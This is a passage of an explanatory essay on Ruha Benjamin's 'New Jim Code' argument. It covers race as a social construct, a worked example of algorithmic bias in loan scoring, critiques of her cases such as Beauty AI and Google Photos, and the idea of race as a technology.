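# How race is built into technology: Ruha Benjamin's argument and the evidence for it

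## Ruha Benjamin, race as a social construct, and the ideas the argument builds on

Ruha Benjamin is an American sociologist at Princeton University who studies how science, medicine and technology absorb existing social inequalities and pass them on. In her best-known book, *Race After Technology* (2019), she uses the term "New Jim Code" for new technologies that reproduce racial inequity but that people regard as more objective or progressive than past discrimination. Her examples range from cameras to software that learns from data. The argument builds on older ideas about what race is and how racism can persist when hardly anyone admits to it. Testing it also requires a few terms from machine learning.

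### From stem cells to software

Benjamin earned her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2008 and taught at Boston University from 2010 to 2014. She now holds a chair in African American Studies at Princeton and directs the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab, according to *Ruha Benjamin* (2024), a profile the MacArthur Foundation published when it awarded her a fellowship.

Benjamin's first book came out of her time in a training program for young scientists funded by California's stem cell agency. The agency was created after voters passed Proposition 71 in 2004, the same year they narrowly rejected a measure that would have required sizable companies to provide health insurance. The program admitted Benjamin, as the one social scientist, and one law student to a cohort of bioengineers. In BU Today's *CAS Prof’s Book Explores Social Impact of Stem Cell Research*, she recalled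 that people kept asking her why some communities distrusted the research and stayed out of clinical trials, but nobody wanted her to find out why so many others were exuberant about something that was still only a promise.

In *People's Science*, Benjamin (2013) took up both questions. She argued that researchers eagerly embrace marginalised people as test subjects, who then often cannot afford the treatments as patients. In egg donation, for example, couples who want a baby may care about a donor's education or race, but a laboratory doesn't, and may actively want genetic variety. As a result, she told BU Today, poor women and women of colour are more likely to supply eggs for research than for private fertility treatment. Selecting donors without regard to race still shifts a medical risk onto particular groups, even if nobody involved dislikes them. Benjamin later looked for the same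 effect in software.

Benjamin's turn to computing also had a personal source. In the preface to *Race after Technology*, she describes a childhood off Crenshaw Boulevard in Los Angeles, where police lined boys up for pat-downs and helicopters flew low enough to shake the roof. She writes that data systems still monitor people, but there is no longer a helicopter to point at. *Captivating Technology* (Benjamin, 2019), published the same year, collects essays on tools that began in prisons and policing, such as electronic ankle monitors and crime-prediction software, and then spread to hospitals, schools, banks and shops. Individual essays cover the Tuskegee experiments, credit scores and the surveillance of shop workers.

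Benjamin's two books since then are less about devices and more about who gets to decide what people build. *Viral Justice* (2022), which Princeton Alumni Weekly calls part memoir and part manifesto, is about small everyday choices that spread. The MacArthur Foundation's examples are doulas who work for fairer births and tenants who organise against the legacy of redlining, the old practice of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods. *Imagination* (2024) warns against the private utopias of technology magnates, in which, according to Publishers Weekly, the well-off escape problems instead of solving them.

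In a Washington lecture in September 2026, Benjamin argued that the people and companies behind AI are responsible for its harms, not the technology itself (UCC Media Justice Ministry, *Unlearn, imagine, build anew*, 2026). Two months later in Singapore, she cited the algorithm that British authorities used to grade students during the pandemic as an example of bias that appears objective, and asked her audience to stop equating innovation with social progress (Ong, *American scholar Ruha Benjamin on seeding a new reality with AI*, 2026).

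### Race as a social construct

Benjamin argues that people build race into technology, and she treats race as a social construct. In her view, law, custom and classification, not biology, created racial groups, which still have real effects.

This is the mainstream position among scientists who study human variation. The American Association of Physical Anthropologists (AAPA, 2019), now the American Association of Biological Anthropologists (AABA), holds that socially recognised races are not biological categories and that Western societies constructed them over the last five centuries, alongside European colonial expansion. It adds that humans do not fall into distinct continental types or racial genetic clusters. Wagner, Yu and colleagues (2016) analysed a 2012 national survey of anthropologists and found a consensus that there are no human biological races, along with a recognition that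 race exists as lived social experience.

The claim is compatible with the fact that people differ genetically, in ways that partly reflect where their ancestors lived. But biology does not divide people into a few groups with boundaries where custom draws them. From 1910, for example, Virginia classed anyone with at least one-sixteenth Black ancestry as "colored". In 1924 legislators tightened the rule so that almost any known non-White ancestor kept a person from being classed as White. Someone with a single Black great-great-great-grandparent was therefore White under the old law but not under the new one, though their body and ancestry had not changed.

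The effects of such lines are real, since schooling, marriage and the vote depended on them. The American Anthropological Association (AAA) concludes that present-day inequalities between racial groups come from historical and current social circumstances, not biological inheritance.

*Passing, Traveling and Reality*, a philosophy paper in the journal *Noûs*, distinguishes a weak use of "social construction", which means only that race is not a robust biological kind, from a stronger use, which means that race is real but not biological. Sceptics reject the stronger view because they hold that races, like witches, do not exist. Some naturalists reject it because they hold that races may exist as populations of interest to biology, though without the social significance people once gave them. Scholars also disagree about whether race requires hierarchy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia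 of Philosophy, some find race inconceivable without a ranking of groups, while others think egalitarian relations between races are possible.

Most of Benjamin's case holds whichever side is right. For example, a reader can agree that a risk score wrongly flags more Black people than White people while granting only that people sort one another into those groups, which even the sceptic accepts. Her further claim, that race is itself a tool for ranking people, also requires the ranking to be part of what race is.

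This also matters for anyone who works with data, because a column headed "race" records an answer that somebody picked from the options on a form, rather than a measurement of the body. Those options change over time. For example, the US census listed "Mexican" as a race in 1930 and had dropped it by 1940.

### Institutional and colour-blind racism

In *Black Power* (1967), the activist Kwame Ture (then known as Stokely Carmichael) and the political scientist Charles V. Hamilton distinguished two kinds of racism. Individual racism consists of acts by particular people, such as the bombing of a Black church in Birmingham, Alabama. Institutional racism works through the ordinary running of respected institutions, so its harms may have no single culprit. In Birmingham, they wrote, five hundred Black babies died each year because they lacked proper food, shelter and medical care.

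This way of thinking shifts attention from motives to results. Benjamin applies it to technology, which she wants people to judge by its outcomes, whatever its makers believed or intended. One weakness of this approach is that a gap between groups can have several causes. The economist Thomas Sowell argued in *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018) that a gap alone does not reveal discrimination. Anyone who alleges institutional racism must therefore explain which rule, acting on which people, produced the gap.

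One of Benjamin's examples meets that standard fairly well. The first Trump administration proposed work requirements for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. Some Republican-controlled states sought to exempt people in areas of high unemployment. On its face, the exemption could help poor people of any race. But Black Americans in city centres would mostly miss out, because wealthier suburbs nearby lowered the unemployment rate for the whole area, while poor White residents of rural areas would qualify. Benjamin reads the exemption as deliberate, though it would have the same effect even if no lawmaker had considered race.

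The sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva studied how people defend arrangements like this. For *Racism without Racists* (2003), he drew on surveys and interviews with college students and Detroit residents, and found that White respondents seldom voiced open prejudice and explained racial inequality in other ways. Some said that equal opportunity rules out special help for anyone. Others attributed segregation to a natural preference for one's own kind, blamed the culture of the disadvantaged group, or thought discrimination was mostly over. Bonilla-Silva called this colour-blind racism. The label is contentious, since a person can hold the equal-treatment argument sincerely and on principle. He argued that such explanations leave the inequality in place and give people a reason to ignore it.

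### Jim Crow and the "new Jim Crow"

Jim Crow was a character in a minstrel show of the 1830s that mocked Black people. The name later became shorthand for legal racial segregation in the US South, under laws that named race openly. Benjamin dates this period from the 1890s to the 1950s, although Congress did not pass the main federal laws against segregation until 1964 and 1965.

The legal scholar Michelle Alexander argued in *The New Jim Crow* (2010) that the American penal system does much of what Jim Crow laws did, without anyone needing to mention race. In her account, police and prosecutors fight the war on drugs mainly in poor Black neighbourhoods, although people of different races use and sell drugs at similar rates. The resulting convictions leave people with criminal records, and employers, landlords and state governments may then lawfully refuse them jobs, homes, benefits and,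 in many states, the vote. Alexander calls the result a new racial caste system.

The analogy has critics who share Alexander's dislike of mass imprisonment. The legal scholar James Forman Jr. objected in *Racial Critiques of Mass Incarceration* (2012) that it focuses on drug offences, when people convicted of violent crimes made up a much larger share of prisoners. This limits how much of the prison population's size the drug war can explain. The objection is weaker against the part Benjamin borrows, the move from openly racial rules to rules that look neutral but sort people in much the same way.

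Benjamin also argues that criticism of mass incarceration helped to create the market for ankle monitors and crime-prediction software. As more people came to see mass incarceration as a scandal, she says, they looked for alternatives that seemed humane or objective, and found these technologies.

### Earlier work on race and digital systems

Benjamin recounts that early writing on race and the internet mostly took one of two forms. Researchers on the "digital divide" worried that Black and poor Americans lacked computers and internet connections, as though access would end inequality. Optimists expected race to fade online, where nobody could see who was typing. She objects that in both accounts technology affects race, but ideas about race never seem to affect how technology is designed.

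Benjamin's argument builds on earlier work by several scholars. Lisa Nakamura showed how digital culture stereotypes minorities, casting Asian Americans as the solution and Black people as the problem. Jessie Daniels documented how White nationalists built communities on the web and later flourished on Twitter, contrary to hopes that the internet would be raceless. In *Dark Matters* (2015), Simone Browne traced the surveillance of Black people from slave ships and slave patrols to airport checkpoints, showing that it began long before computers. Safiya Noble, in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), found that Google searches for "Black girls" returned pornography, and blamed neglect or the profit motive. Virginia Eubanks, in *Automating Inequality* (2018), investigated automated systems for welfare, housing and child protection that subject poor families to scrutiny richer families escape.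 Eubanks calls this the "digital poorhouse", a term Benjamin considers related to her own "New Jim Code".

Most of this work relies on case studies, archives and interviews. Such evidence can establish that something happened and suggest how. It is much weaker at showing how often it happens or which people it happens to more than others, and many disputes about biased algorithms depend on those two questions.

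### How a machine-learning system is trained

A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A bank, for example, might want to predict which loan applicants will miss payments, using a file on 10,000 past borrowers. Each row gives a person's income, years in their current job, postcode, and whether they missed a payment within two years. The file is the training data. The system learns to predict the last column, which is called the target or label.

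In the simplest version, the system multiplies each input by a number, called its weight, and adds up the results to get a risk score. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first scores are useless. The program compares the scores with what the borrowers actually did, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. The bank then scores new applicants and flags everyone above a threshold it chooses. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is first trained by the same process on a much larger scale, to predict the next piece of text.

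The bank's file has no column for race, but in a segregated city a postcode is a good predictor of race. If borrowers from one district missed more payments, the program will put weight on the district. The postcode then works as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. Benjamin gives the commercial example of Netflix, which doesn't need to ask viewers their race because their viewing and search histories help it predict who will respond to a poster featuring a film's Black actors.

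The outcome a system is trained to predict can also be a proxy. The bank wants to know who is able to repay, but its records show missed payments. If its staff used to charge Black borrowers higher interest, some of those borrowers fell behind because of the interest, and the system learns the effect of the bank's old pricing as if it were a fact about the customers. The records also leave out people whom loan officers turned away, because they never got the chance to repay.

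To check the predictions, suppose the bank scores 1,000 new applicants, lends to all of them anyway, and waits two years.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 500 |
| Missed a payment | 100 | 50 |
| Repaid on time | 400 | 450 |
| Missed a payment, and the system had flagged them | 60 | 30 |
| Repaid on time, but the system had flagged them | 72 | 36 |

The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in a group, here 20 percent for Black applicants and 10 percent for White applicants. A false positive is someone the system flagged who then repaid on time. The false positive rate is the share of all those who repaid that the system had flagged, which is 18 percent for Black applicants (72 of 400) and 8 percent for White applicants (36 of 450). A Black applicant who would have repaid is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as a White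 applicant who would have repaid. But the share of flagged applicants who repaid is 55 percent in both groups (72 of 132 and 36 of 66), so the bank can report that its flags are equally reliable for both.

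## The argument of Race After Technology

*Race After Technology* is about systems like the bank's in the loan example, which can treat Black borrowers worse even if nobody at the bank dislikes them. The book's introduction, *The New Jim Code*, uses that term for technologies that reproduce existing inequities but that people promote and see as "more objective or progressive" than older discrimination. The term therefore doesn't cover a tool that harms Black people but that everybody already distrusts. White nationalist campaigns on Twitter aren't Benjamin's main concern either, because she thinks they are easy to recognise.

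### The steps of the argument

Benjamin argues mostly through examples. Set out in order, her reasoning is roughly this:

1. Designers have to decide which problem to solve, and for whom, and these judgments become part of the system.
2. Many systems also learn from data, and the data come from a society that has long treated racial groups unequally.
3. Companies and public agencies present the results as objective, or at least as less biased than a person's decision.
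4. An automated system can deal with far more people than a prejudiced official could, and the people it turns down have no particular boss or banker to report.

Benjamin concludes that automation can hide, speed up and deepen discrimination while appearing neutral or even kind, whatever its makers intended.

She illustrates the first step with an anecdote from Apple. In 2015 a team there was working on how Siri, the company's voice assistant, handled Australian, Singaporean and Indian English. One member asked about African American English, and his boss answered that Apple's products were for the premium market. This is one employee's recollection, so it can't show how often companies reason this way, but it is a clear example of the kind of judgment Benjamin means, a commercial decision about whose speech was worth the work.

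The second step of her argument concerns Google's image search. *Default Discrimination* (2019), the book's second chapter, recounts how users found in 2016 that "three Black teenagers" brought up police mug shots while "three White teenagers" brought up cheerful young people. Google replied that its results reflected what was on the web and how people described it there. Benjamin accepts this explanation but does not think it excuses Google, because the company could already adjust its results. A search for "Black girls", which once returned pornography, later returned pictures of the founders of Black Girls Code and the #MeToo movement. She thinks Google had lacked only the awareness and incentive to make that change sooner.

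The third step has a long history. Benjamin cites the historian Khalil Muhammad, who found that nineteenth-century writers used statistics and social surveys to make a supposedly impartial case for White superiority. People were already presenting prejudice as objective measurement then, so what is new about the New Jim Code must be the speed of automated decisions and the difficulty of challenging them.

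Her best evidence of that difficulty is California's gang database. An audit found that it listed babies under one year old, some of them as self-described gang members. Some entries were scheduled to remain for more than a hundred years, although federal rules required their removal after five. Black and Latino people made up 87 percent of those listed, and people could be listed without knowing it. Paper records could contain the same mistakes, but Benjamin points out that data sharing lets a label such as "risky" follow a person from one agency to the next much more efficiently.

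Even if all four steps are true, the conclusion doesn't follow for a particular system without one more premise, that the system used the inequality in its data against people who were already worse off. Unequal data can also direct help to people who need it. A map of untreated illness in a segregated city will point to Black districts, and a health service could respond by opening clinics there. Benjamin is wary even of this use. According to *The Ghost in the Machine*, a largely favourable review in The Nation, she argues that "hot-spotting", which uses location data to steer health care towards areas with many high-need patients, often follows the logic of racial profiling. Only evidence about patients' later care and health can settle whether hot-spotting harms them.

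### Four dimensions of the New Jim Code

Benjamin divides the New Jim Code into four dimensions and gives each a chapter. Engineered inequity amplifies hierarchy by explicitly ranking people, as in a program that scores faces for beauty. Default discrimination arises when designers reproduce social divisions by ignoring them. Her examples of this include a navigation app that misread Malcolm X's name and a parole questionnaire that omits race but covers work, money and neighbourhood.

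People experience coded exposure when devices either fail to show them properly or watch them too closely. *Discriminatory data*, another favourable review, published in Radical Philosophy, notes that Polaroid cameras left dark-skinned people underexposed, while surveillance cameras disproportionately monitor them. Benjamin uses "technological benevolence" to describe products that promise to fix a problem but reproduce it in another form. One example is Promise, an app that tracks people awaiting trial so that fewer of them have to pay bail. Kwon notes in *Race After Technology Book Review* that the app keeps them under continuous surveillance.

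The categories overlap. The beauty contest is engineered inequity because it openly ranked people, but its organisers hadn't expected the racial result, which is typical of default discrimination. The chapter on engineered inequity also includes a soap dispenser that doesn't respond to dark skin, although it ranks nobody.

Part of the problem is that coded exposure differs in kind from the other categories. When Benjamin summarises her case, both in the introduction and in a lecture also called *The New Jim Code*, she mentions only designs that amplify hierarchies, ignore divisions, or try to fix bias and fail. Those are ways in which designers deal with inequality. Coded exposure happens to the person in front of the camera, who is seen badly or too much, and any of those designs can cause it.

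Benjamin's word "dimensions" allows for overlap, so she isn't contradicting herself. But the overlap makes the scheme less useful for choosing a remedy. Officials can abolish an explicit ranking, while a designer who overlooked a group needs to test the product on more people.

### Beauty AI

Benjamin (2019), in *Engineered Inequity*, describes a 2016 contest run by Youth Laboratories, an organisation based in Australia and Hong Kong, which billed it as the first international beauty contest judged by artificial intelligence. Contestants downloaded an app and took a selfie without makeup, glasses or a beard. Programs assessed the faces for wrinkles, symmetry, skin colour, gender, age group, ethnicity and other features. More than 6,000 people from about 100 countries entered. Of the 44 winners, all but six were White, and only one had visibly dark skin. The organisers expressed dismay that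 "the robots did not like people with dark skin".

The software learned from photographs that people had labelled, although The Guardian's *A beauty contest was judged by AI* (2016) reports that the contest was supposed to rely on objective factors. In the loan example, the label recorded whether a borrower had missed a payment, so the bank could check its forecasts against what happened. Nobody can check a beauty score this way, because the labels record only what the labellers admired. Benjamin concludes that the contest encoded the preferences of its programmers and of everyone whose data the software learned from. She quotes the Columbia professor Bernard Harcourt, who called the idea of a racially neutral conception of beauty "simply mind-boggling".

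The result doesn't show which part of the process went wrong. The labellers may have preferred light skin. The training photographs may have included so few dark-skinned faces that the scores for them were close to guesswork. Or the programs may have used skin colour directly, since it was on the list of features.

The size of the skew is also uncertain. Most contestants were White, though many people of colour entered, according to an account on Haverford College's website. The jury picked 38 White winners. A jury indifferent to race would have picked about 26 if 60 percent of the entrants were White, and about 37 if 85 percent were.

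Benjamin thinks more was at stake than who won the contest. The team included researchers on ageing, who hoped to learn about people's health from photographs. She objects that if beauty counts as a sign of health and nearly all the winners are White, the contest implies that darker people are unhealthy, which is an old idea in eugenics. The practical danger depends on someone using such scores in medicine or insurance, and she gives no example of this. Even a sympathetic reviewer in Radical Philosophy found it unclear how far technology codifies beauty.

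### China's social credit system

Benjamin's other main example of engineered inequity is China's social credit system. In her account, the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a plan in 2014 to score citizens' trustworthiness, with compulsory enrolment from 2020. The system would build on private apps that tracked purchases and pastimes. These treated too many hours of video games as a sign of idleness and buying diapers as a sign of responsibility. A low score could prevent someone from getting a job, a mortgage or a plane ticket, and having the wrong friends could lower it.

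This account has proved inaccurate. At the end of 2020, China had a mix of official blacklists, local pilot schemes and commercial ratings, but no compulsory national score for individuals. Some of the penalties were real. Courts could stop people from buying plane and high-speed train tickets, but for defying a judgment, not for having a low total score. The examples of diapers and video games came from an executive's description of Sesame Credit, a commercial service run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, not from a government rule. Benjamin relied largely on press reports, and many Western journalists had also conflated the commercial and official schemes.

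The example also has little to do with race. The exception is an app that people had to install in Xinjiang, a mostly Muslim region with a large ethnic minority population, to track "terrorist and illegal content". But the app was a surveillance tool and gave nobody a score. To connect credit scoring with race, Benjamin asks readers to imagine an American scheme that awards points for diapers bought in the suburbs and deducts points for diapers bought in poorer parts of the city, though she doesn't claim that anyone has built one.

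### "Malcolm Ten" and the meaning of a glitch

In November 2013 Allison Bland, a media specialist at Princeton, was driving through Brooklyn when Google Maps directed her to turn right on "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". The software had read the X in Malcolm X's name as a Roman numeral. Radical Philosophy quotes Bland's Twitter post about the error, in which she said she then knew there were no Black engineers working at Google.

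Benjamin points out that the program was doing what its designers wanted, and that getting a computer to read X as ten was a hard-won technical achievement. The designers had thought about numerals, but not about a Black political leader with a street in Brooklyn. She therefore treats the error as evidence about whose concerns set the technology industry's priorities, while most people would call it a glitch, meaning a small, passing fault in a system that otherwise works.

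One error is weak evidence that the engineers had a blind spot about race. A rule that turns a lone X into "ten" would misread the name of anyone with the surname X, but Malcolm X is almost the only famous person who has it. Engineers without that blind spot might have missed the error because it was rare. Deciding between the two explanations would require comparing error rates for streets named after Black and White figures, or how quickly the company corrected each kind of mistake, and Benjamin makes neither comparison.

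The error also isn't evidence of who worked at Google, and Benjamin herself gives a reason to doubt Bland's inference in her first chapter. She writes that a Black programmer works amid the same racial assumptions and commercial pressures as her colleagues and could write software that perpetuates stereotypes. If the programmer noticed the problem, she might not have the power to fix it.

Benjamin gives a more convincing example from outside computing. In 2014 a recording became public in which Donald Sterling, then the owner of the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team, complained about a friend associating with Black people in public. The remark caused a scandal, but years earlier the Justice Department had sued Sterling, who was also a property magnate, over allegations that he refused to rent to Black and Latino tenants in Beverly Hills. Here the "glitch" was a sign of something larger,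 and people could tell because there was separate evidence about his housing business. There is no such evidence for the map error. Benjamin also describes the error as a form of "digital gentrification" that mirrors the displacement of city residents, but this is only a comparison, since mispronouncing a street name doesn't raise anyone's rent.

The journalist Meredith Broussard has since made a similar argument at book length. According to the extract in Porchlight Books' *More Than a Glitch*, a glitch is a temporary blip, whereas a quick code update can't remove a structural bias. Yet quick updates did remove some of the faults that Benjamin describes. Benjamin herself says that spellcheckers that once accepted "underserved" but marked "overserved" as a mistake now tend to recognise both. The structural claim is better understood as a prediction that, if the industry's priorities are the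 cause, companies will fix one error and go on producing others like it.

### Can a machine be racist without intent?

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, clicked on a link to a friend's pictures in Google Photos, a new service that sorted photographs into folders by their content. One folder, labeled "gorillas", contained more than 80 photographs that Alciné had taken of a Black friend at a concert, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist* (2021).

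The linguist John McWhorter discussed the episode in Time magazine the following year. In the passages Benjamin quotes, he argues that machines can't be racists because they have "neither brains nor intention", and he denies that anyone at Google "giggled" while programming the software to mislabel Black people. He also objects that "racist technology" implies that the designers and the people who hire them are racists. A 2016 article in the New Statesman likewise held that an AI in itself can't be racist, but concluded that humans therefore needed fixing instead.

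Benjamin agrees that robots aren't sentient, but she rejects the assumption that racism requires a wish to harm. Her example is an insurance adjuster who enters a customer's credit score into a formula. The adjuster may be indifferent to race, but the score reflects decades of housing and economic policy that concentrated wealth in White families, so that history still affects what the customer pays.

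She also argues that nobody can design anything without a purpose and an intended user in mind, so calling bias "unintentional" is misleading. This is a weak reply to McWhorter. Google's engineers intended to sort photographs, but it doesn't follow that they intended anything about Black people.

Benjamin's point about responsibility is much stronger. A company that takes the credit and the profit when its product works can't dismiss the failures as accidents. Once it knows that a product has a discriminatory effect, leaving the design unchanged is a choice. Similarly, a manufacturer can be liable for negligence without having meant to hurt anyone. McWhorter is probably right that nobody at Google meant to insult Alciné's friend, but that leaves open whether the company should have tested the software on more photographs of Black people before releasing it.

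Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "racist". McWhorter uses it for a fault in a person, while Benjamin uses it for anything that keeps racial inequality going. Her usage allows an investigation to continue even when no individual is found to be at fault, and The Nation praises her for looking at what companies do rather than what they say they believe. The disadvantage is that most people still hear the word as an accusation. Benjamin reports that at a Princeton workshop in 2017, a Google representative complained that people had begun to treat faulty algorithms like obnoxious humans rather than malfunctioning machines.

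### How much the examples prove

A single racist program shows that such programs can exist, but not how common they are or whether most new systems make racial inequality worse.

At the end of her first chapter, Benjamin asks whether every form of technological prediction or personalisation has racist effects, and answers "Not necessarily". She calls for suspicion, especially when somebody promises that a product will be better, faster and fairer. Elsewhere in the chapter she goes further, writing that it will be nearly impossible for robots designed in a racist world to escape its influence. She adds that machines are likely to become more racist as they learn to think more like humans, though this isn't inevitable.

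The examples are enough to support the modest version of the claim, but the bolder version would require counting harmful and harmless systems in a sample chosen without regard to whether they had caused a scandal. Many of Benjamin's cases became known because something had gone wrong and somebody had posted it online.

How much the examples prove also depends on what Benjamin's terms cover. She defines the New Jim Code, and she describes "race as technology" as the sorting, establishment and enforcement of racial hierarchies. But some of her other terms are very broad. She defines a robot as any machine that can perform a task, whether people direct it or it runs automatically. That definition covers soap dispensers and would also cover kettles. In an endnote, she calls "racist robots" a rhetorical device for opening a discussion of many kinds of technology.

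"Technology" is broader still, because it includes race itself. Some technology is therefore racist by definition, but the definition doesn't settle the interesting question of whether a given camera or algorithm is racist.

Most of the examples are of harm, but technology also brings benefits. A water filtration plant, for example, protects Black residents from disease even if prejudiced officials built it and connected the White districts first. A full assessment would have to weigh these benefits against the harms and compare each system with the people it replaces.

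Discussing Virginia Eubanks's work on automated welfare decisions, Benjamin notes that many studies have found human caseworkers discriminating too. She argues that automation isn't inherently fairer, not that caseworkers are better. That is a good response to vendors who promise fairer decisions, but a welfare office still has to decide which of the two treats its clients less badly.

Benjamin doesn't reject technology altogether. The tools she recommends include Appolition, an app that raises bail money through small donations and, unlike Promise, doesn't track anyone. Kwon, reviewing the book in the Carolina Planning Journal, still finds Benjamin's "abolitionist toolkit" unspecific and aimed more at designers and data analysts than at ordinary users, and some of the examples too thin to follow. The Nation's reviewer says the book's many secondary sources can make it feel like a literature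 review. Synthesizing other work is fine, but the argument can't be stronger than the studies and news stories Benjamin draws on.

### The comparison with Jim Crow

Benjamin adapts Michelle Alexander's title and, in doing so, also takes on some of the difficulties of Alexander's comparison between prisons and segregation. Forman (2012), a sympathetic critic, explains these difficulties in *Racial Critiques of Mass Incarceration*. A former public defender, he says the comparison made him see how thoroughly American society shuts out people with convictions, which he had overlooked when advising clients on guilty pleas.

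He bases his objection about the war on drugs on the prison population, about a quarter of whom were drug offenders and about half violent offenders. He adds that the comparison does not adequately account for Black support for harsh sentences or for White and Hispanic prisoners, and that it obscures class, because mass imprisonment has fallen almost exclusively on the most disadvantaged Black Americans. He also thinks it diminishes the memory of what the original Jim Crow did. The sociologist Loïc Wacquant, whom Benjamin cites on the meaning of "Jim Crow", also rejects the comparison with prisons.

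The point about class also applies to software, because a program that relies on income, credit history or address will affect many poor White people too. The point about drug offences has no direct counterpart in software. Benjamin accepts that the harm extends beyond Black people, but she thinks they tend to experience it first. She mentions predatory lending to Black homeowners and the surveillance of Black neighbourhoods as practices that later spread more widely.

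Benjamin also discusses consent, which Forman found missing from the prison debate. A research director at a company that tailors advertising to ethnic groups asked her whether she would really want to see a White man with a gun in a Facebook ad. Benjamin, whose sister-in-law died in a mass shooting, concedes that such an ad probably wouldn't win her business. People accept tracking partly because it brings them things they like, but she worries that the same filtering can steer housing advertisements away from them.

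Forman's concern about diminishing the past is harder to answer. Benjamin compares the soap dispenser that fails to detect dark skin with the segregated water fountain. She argues that each looks trivial in isolation, and that the path from segregated facilities to lynching was often short. But the law upheld segregation, and a Black person who defied it risked arrest or violence. No law stops a hotel from replacing its soap dispenser, or a guest from complaining about it. The comparison fits better when a judge or a police officer acts on a computer's output, because the person affected faces the power of the state and can't go elsewhere.

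## How an object can carry a racial category

Benjamin holds that race is itself a kind of technology, and that ordinary technology, such as a bridge or a soap dispenser, can help keep a racial hierarchy in place. These claims need different arguments, and a reader can accept one without the other. The claim about race came out of media studies and concerns what people do with a category. The claim about objects has a longer history in the philosophy of technology, where the best-known example is a set of low bridges on Long Island.

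### Race as a technology

The phrase "race as technology" spread in large part through *Race and/as Technology*, a special issue of the film and media journal *Camera Obscura* edited by Joyrich and Chun (2009). Lentin (2022), in *race as a technology*, says that readers have credited her with the idea, but that her main source was Wendy Chun's introduction to the issue.

Chun (2009), in *Race and/as Technology; or, How to Do Things to Race*, proposed asking how people use race instead of what race is. She thought the usual definition of race, as culture and not biology, had achieved less than its supporters hoped, because people who wanted to keep racial groups apart gave cultural reasons instead. One of her examples is the doll test, in which psychologists found that many Black children preferred White dolls. The Supreme Court cited such research in 1954 when it ruled against segregated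 schools. Later, people used the same evidence to argue for separate schools, where Black children could supposedly develop a stronger identity.

Chun's clearest case of race as a technology is the segregated railway carriage. She draws on the historian Grace Elizabeth Hale, who studied the American South after emancipation. Under slavery, "Black" had largely meant "slave", so once slavery ended, White southerners needed another way to mark racial difference. Trains made this harder because well-dressed Black passengers bought first-class tickets and sat among White passengers of the same class. Separate carriages restored a distinction that clothes and manners had blurred. On this account, the carriages helped to produce a difference between the two groups as well as reflecting one.

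Beth Coleman's essay "Race as Technology", in the same issue, compared race to an algorithm that people inherited from the Enlightenment and might reprogram. In Chun's summary, Coleman accepts that people can use race for good or evil, but hopes that treating it as a technique will give them more control over it.

*Innovating inequity* (Benjamin, 2016), an essay discussing David Theo Goldberg's book *Are We Postracial Yet?*, also compares race to a technology but is much less hopeful. It describes race as a technology that causes premature death and needs "routine maintenance and upgrade". It treats predatory lending as an upgrade of redlining, for example, and voter ID laws as an upgrade of violent intimidation at the polls. In a note, Benjamin explains that while Coleman asks readers to disconnect race from biology and genetics, she wants to study how scientists and officials keep reconnecting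 them, often in the name of helping people.

Benjamin's most detailed example comes from Britain. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began a trial of genetic and chemical tests on asylum seekers, mainly East Africans. Somalis fleeing persecution could get asylum, and officials suspected some Kenyans of posing as Somalis. A caseworker who doubted an applicant's story could ask for saliva, hair and nails. Geneticists protested that ancestry doesn't follow national borders, many of which divide ethnic groups. An isotope specialist said her method couldn't show which side of the Kenyan border a person came from. The agency nevertheless used the tests on real cases during the trial. It was treating nationality, a legal status, as something in the body, which is the kind of reconnection Benjamin has in mind.

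In her later book, Benjamin (2019) calls race a tool "designed to stratify and sanctify social injustice". Inga Luchs, who reviewed the book in *From biased robots to race as technology*, finds it unclear whether Benjamin is illustrating Chun's theory or adding one of her own. Benjamin's 2016 essay suggests that she adds to Chun's theory by paying attention to laboratories, instruments and official procedures.

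### Literal claim or metaphor?

Chun explicitly calls the phrase a simile and says that race and technology are comparable but not identical. Benjamin writes that technology is "not only a metaphor" for new forms of inequality. She means that real science and machines help to reproduce race, which doesn't imply that race is a machine.

Whether race is literally a technology depends on how broadly one uses the word. Historians sometimes call bookkeeping or the card index a technology, meaning an organised technique for getting something done. Virginia's racial law of 1924, with its definitions, certificates and registrars, was a technology in that sense, and it was used partly to decide who could marry whom. If the word covers only manufactured devices, calling race a technology is a metaphor. Benjamin's criticisms of particular cameras and programs mostly do not depend on which meaning is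 used.

If race is a tool, some people keep it because it is useful to them, and they will repair it when it stops working. Calling race a social construct doesn't convey this, because the term describes where race came from and is compatible with thinking of it as an old mistake that better information will clear up. Chun criticises the literary scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. for treating race as such a mistake when he described it as a careless use of language, as if more careful language would fix the problem.

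That makes the idea testable. Virginia's legislators tightened their definition of "White" when the old one counted too many people as White, much as the railways separated their passengers when appearance no longer distinguished them. The census fits the idea less well. It dropped "Mexican" as a race after 1930 largely because Mexican Americans and the Mexican government objected, so in that case the people being classified changed the category.

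Benjamin also uses the comparison to draw attention to physical things. She remarks that academics who call race "constructed" rarely think of bricks and mortar. A tool for sorting people needs places to sort them into, such as separate carriages, neighbourhoods and schools.

The comparison can mislead, though. A tool needs a user, but it is easy to write a sentence like "race sorts people" that leaves out the lender or registrar who did the sorting. Barbara and Karen Fields made a related complaint in *Racecraft* (2012), arguing that Americans habitually turn racism, something people do, into race, something people supposedly are. The word "designed" also implies a plan, while many racial categories grew out of piecemeal decisions made for different reasons.

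Another problem is that people also use race to organise against their own mistreatment. The sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant, whom Benjamin quotes, object to accounts that describe racism only as pressure from above. Their point fits Coleman's version better than it fits the idea of race as a tool designed to stratify, because a civil rights group that organises as Black Americans would be using such a tool against its purpose.

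### The bridges on Long Island

The political theorist Langdon Winner took up the question of how a bridge could be racist in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). He argued that an object can be political in two ways. Sometimes people choose one design among several because it gives them power over others. Other technologies more or less require a certain political arrangement, whatever anyone prefers. Winner's example was the atomic bomb, which needs a strict chain of command.

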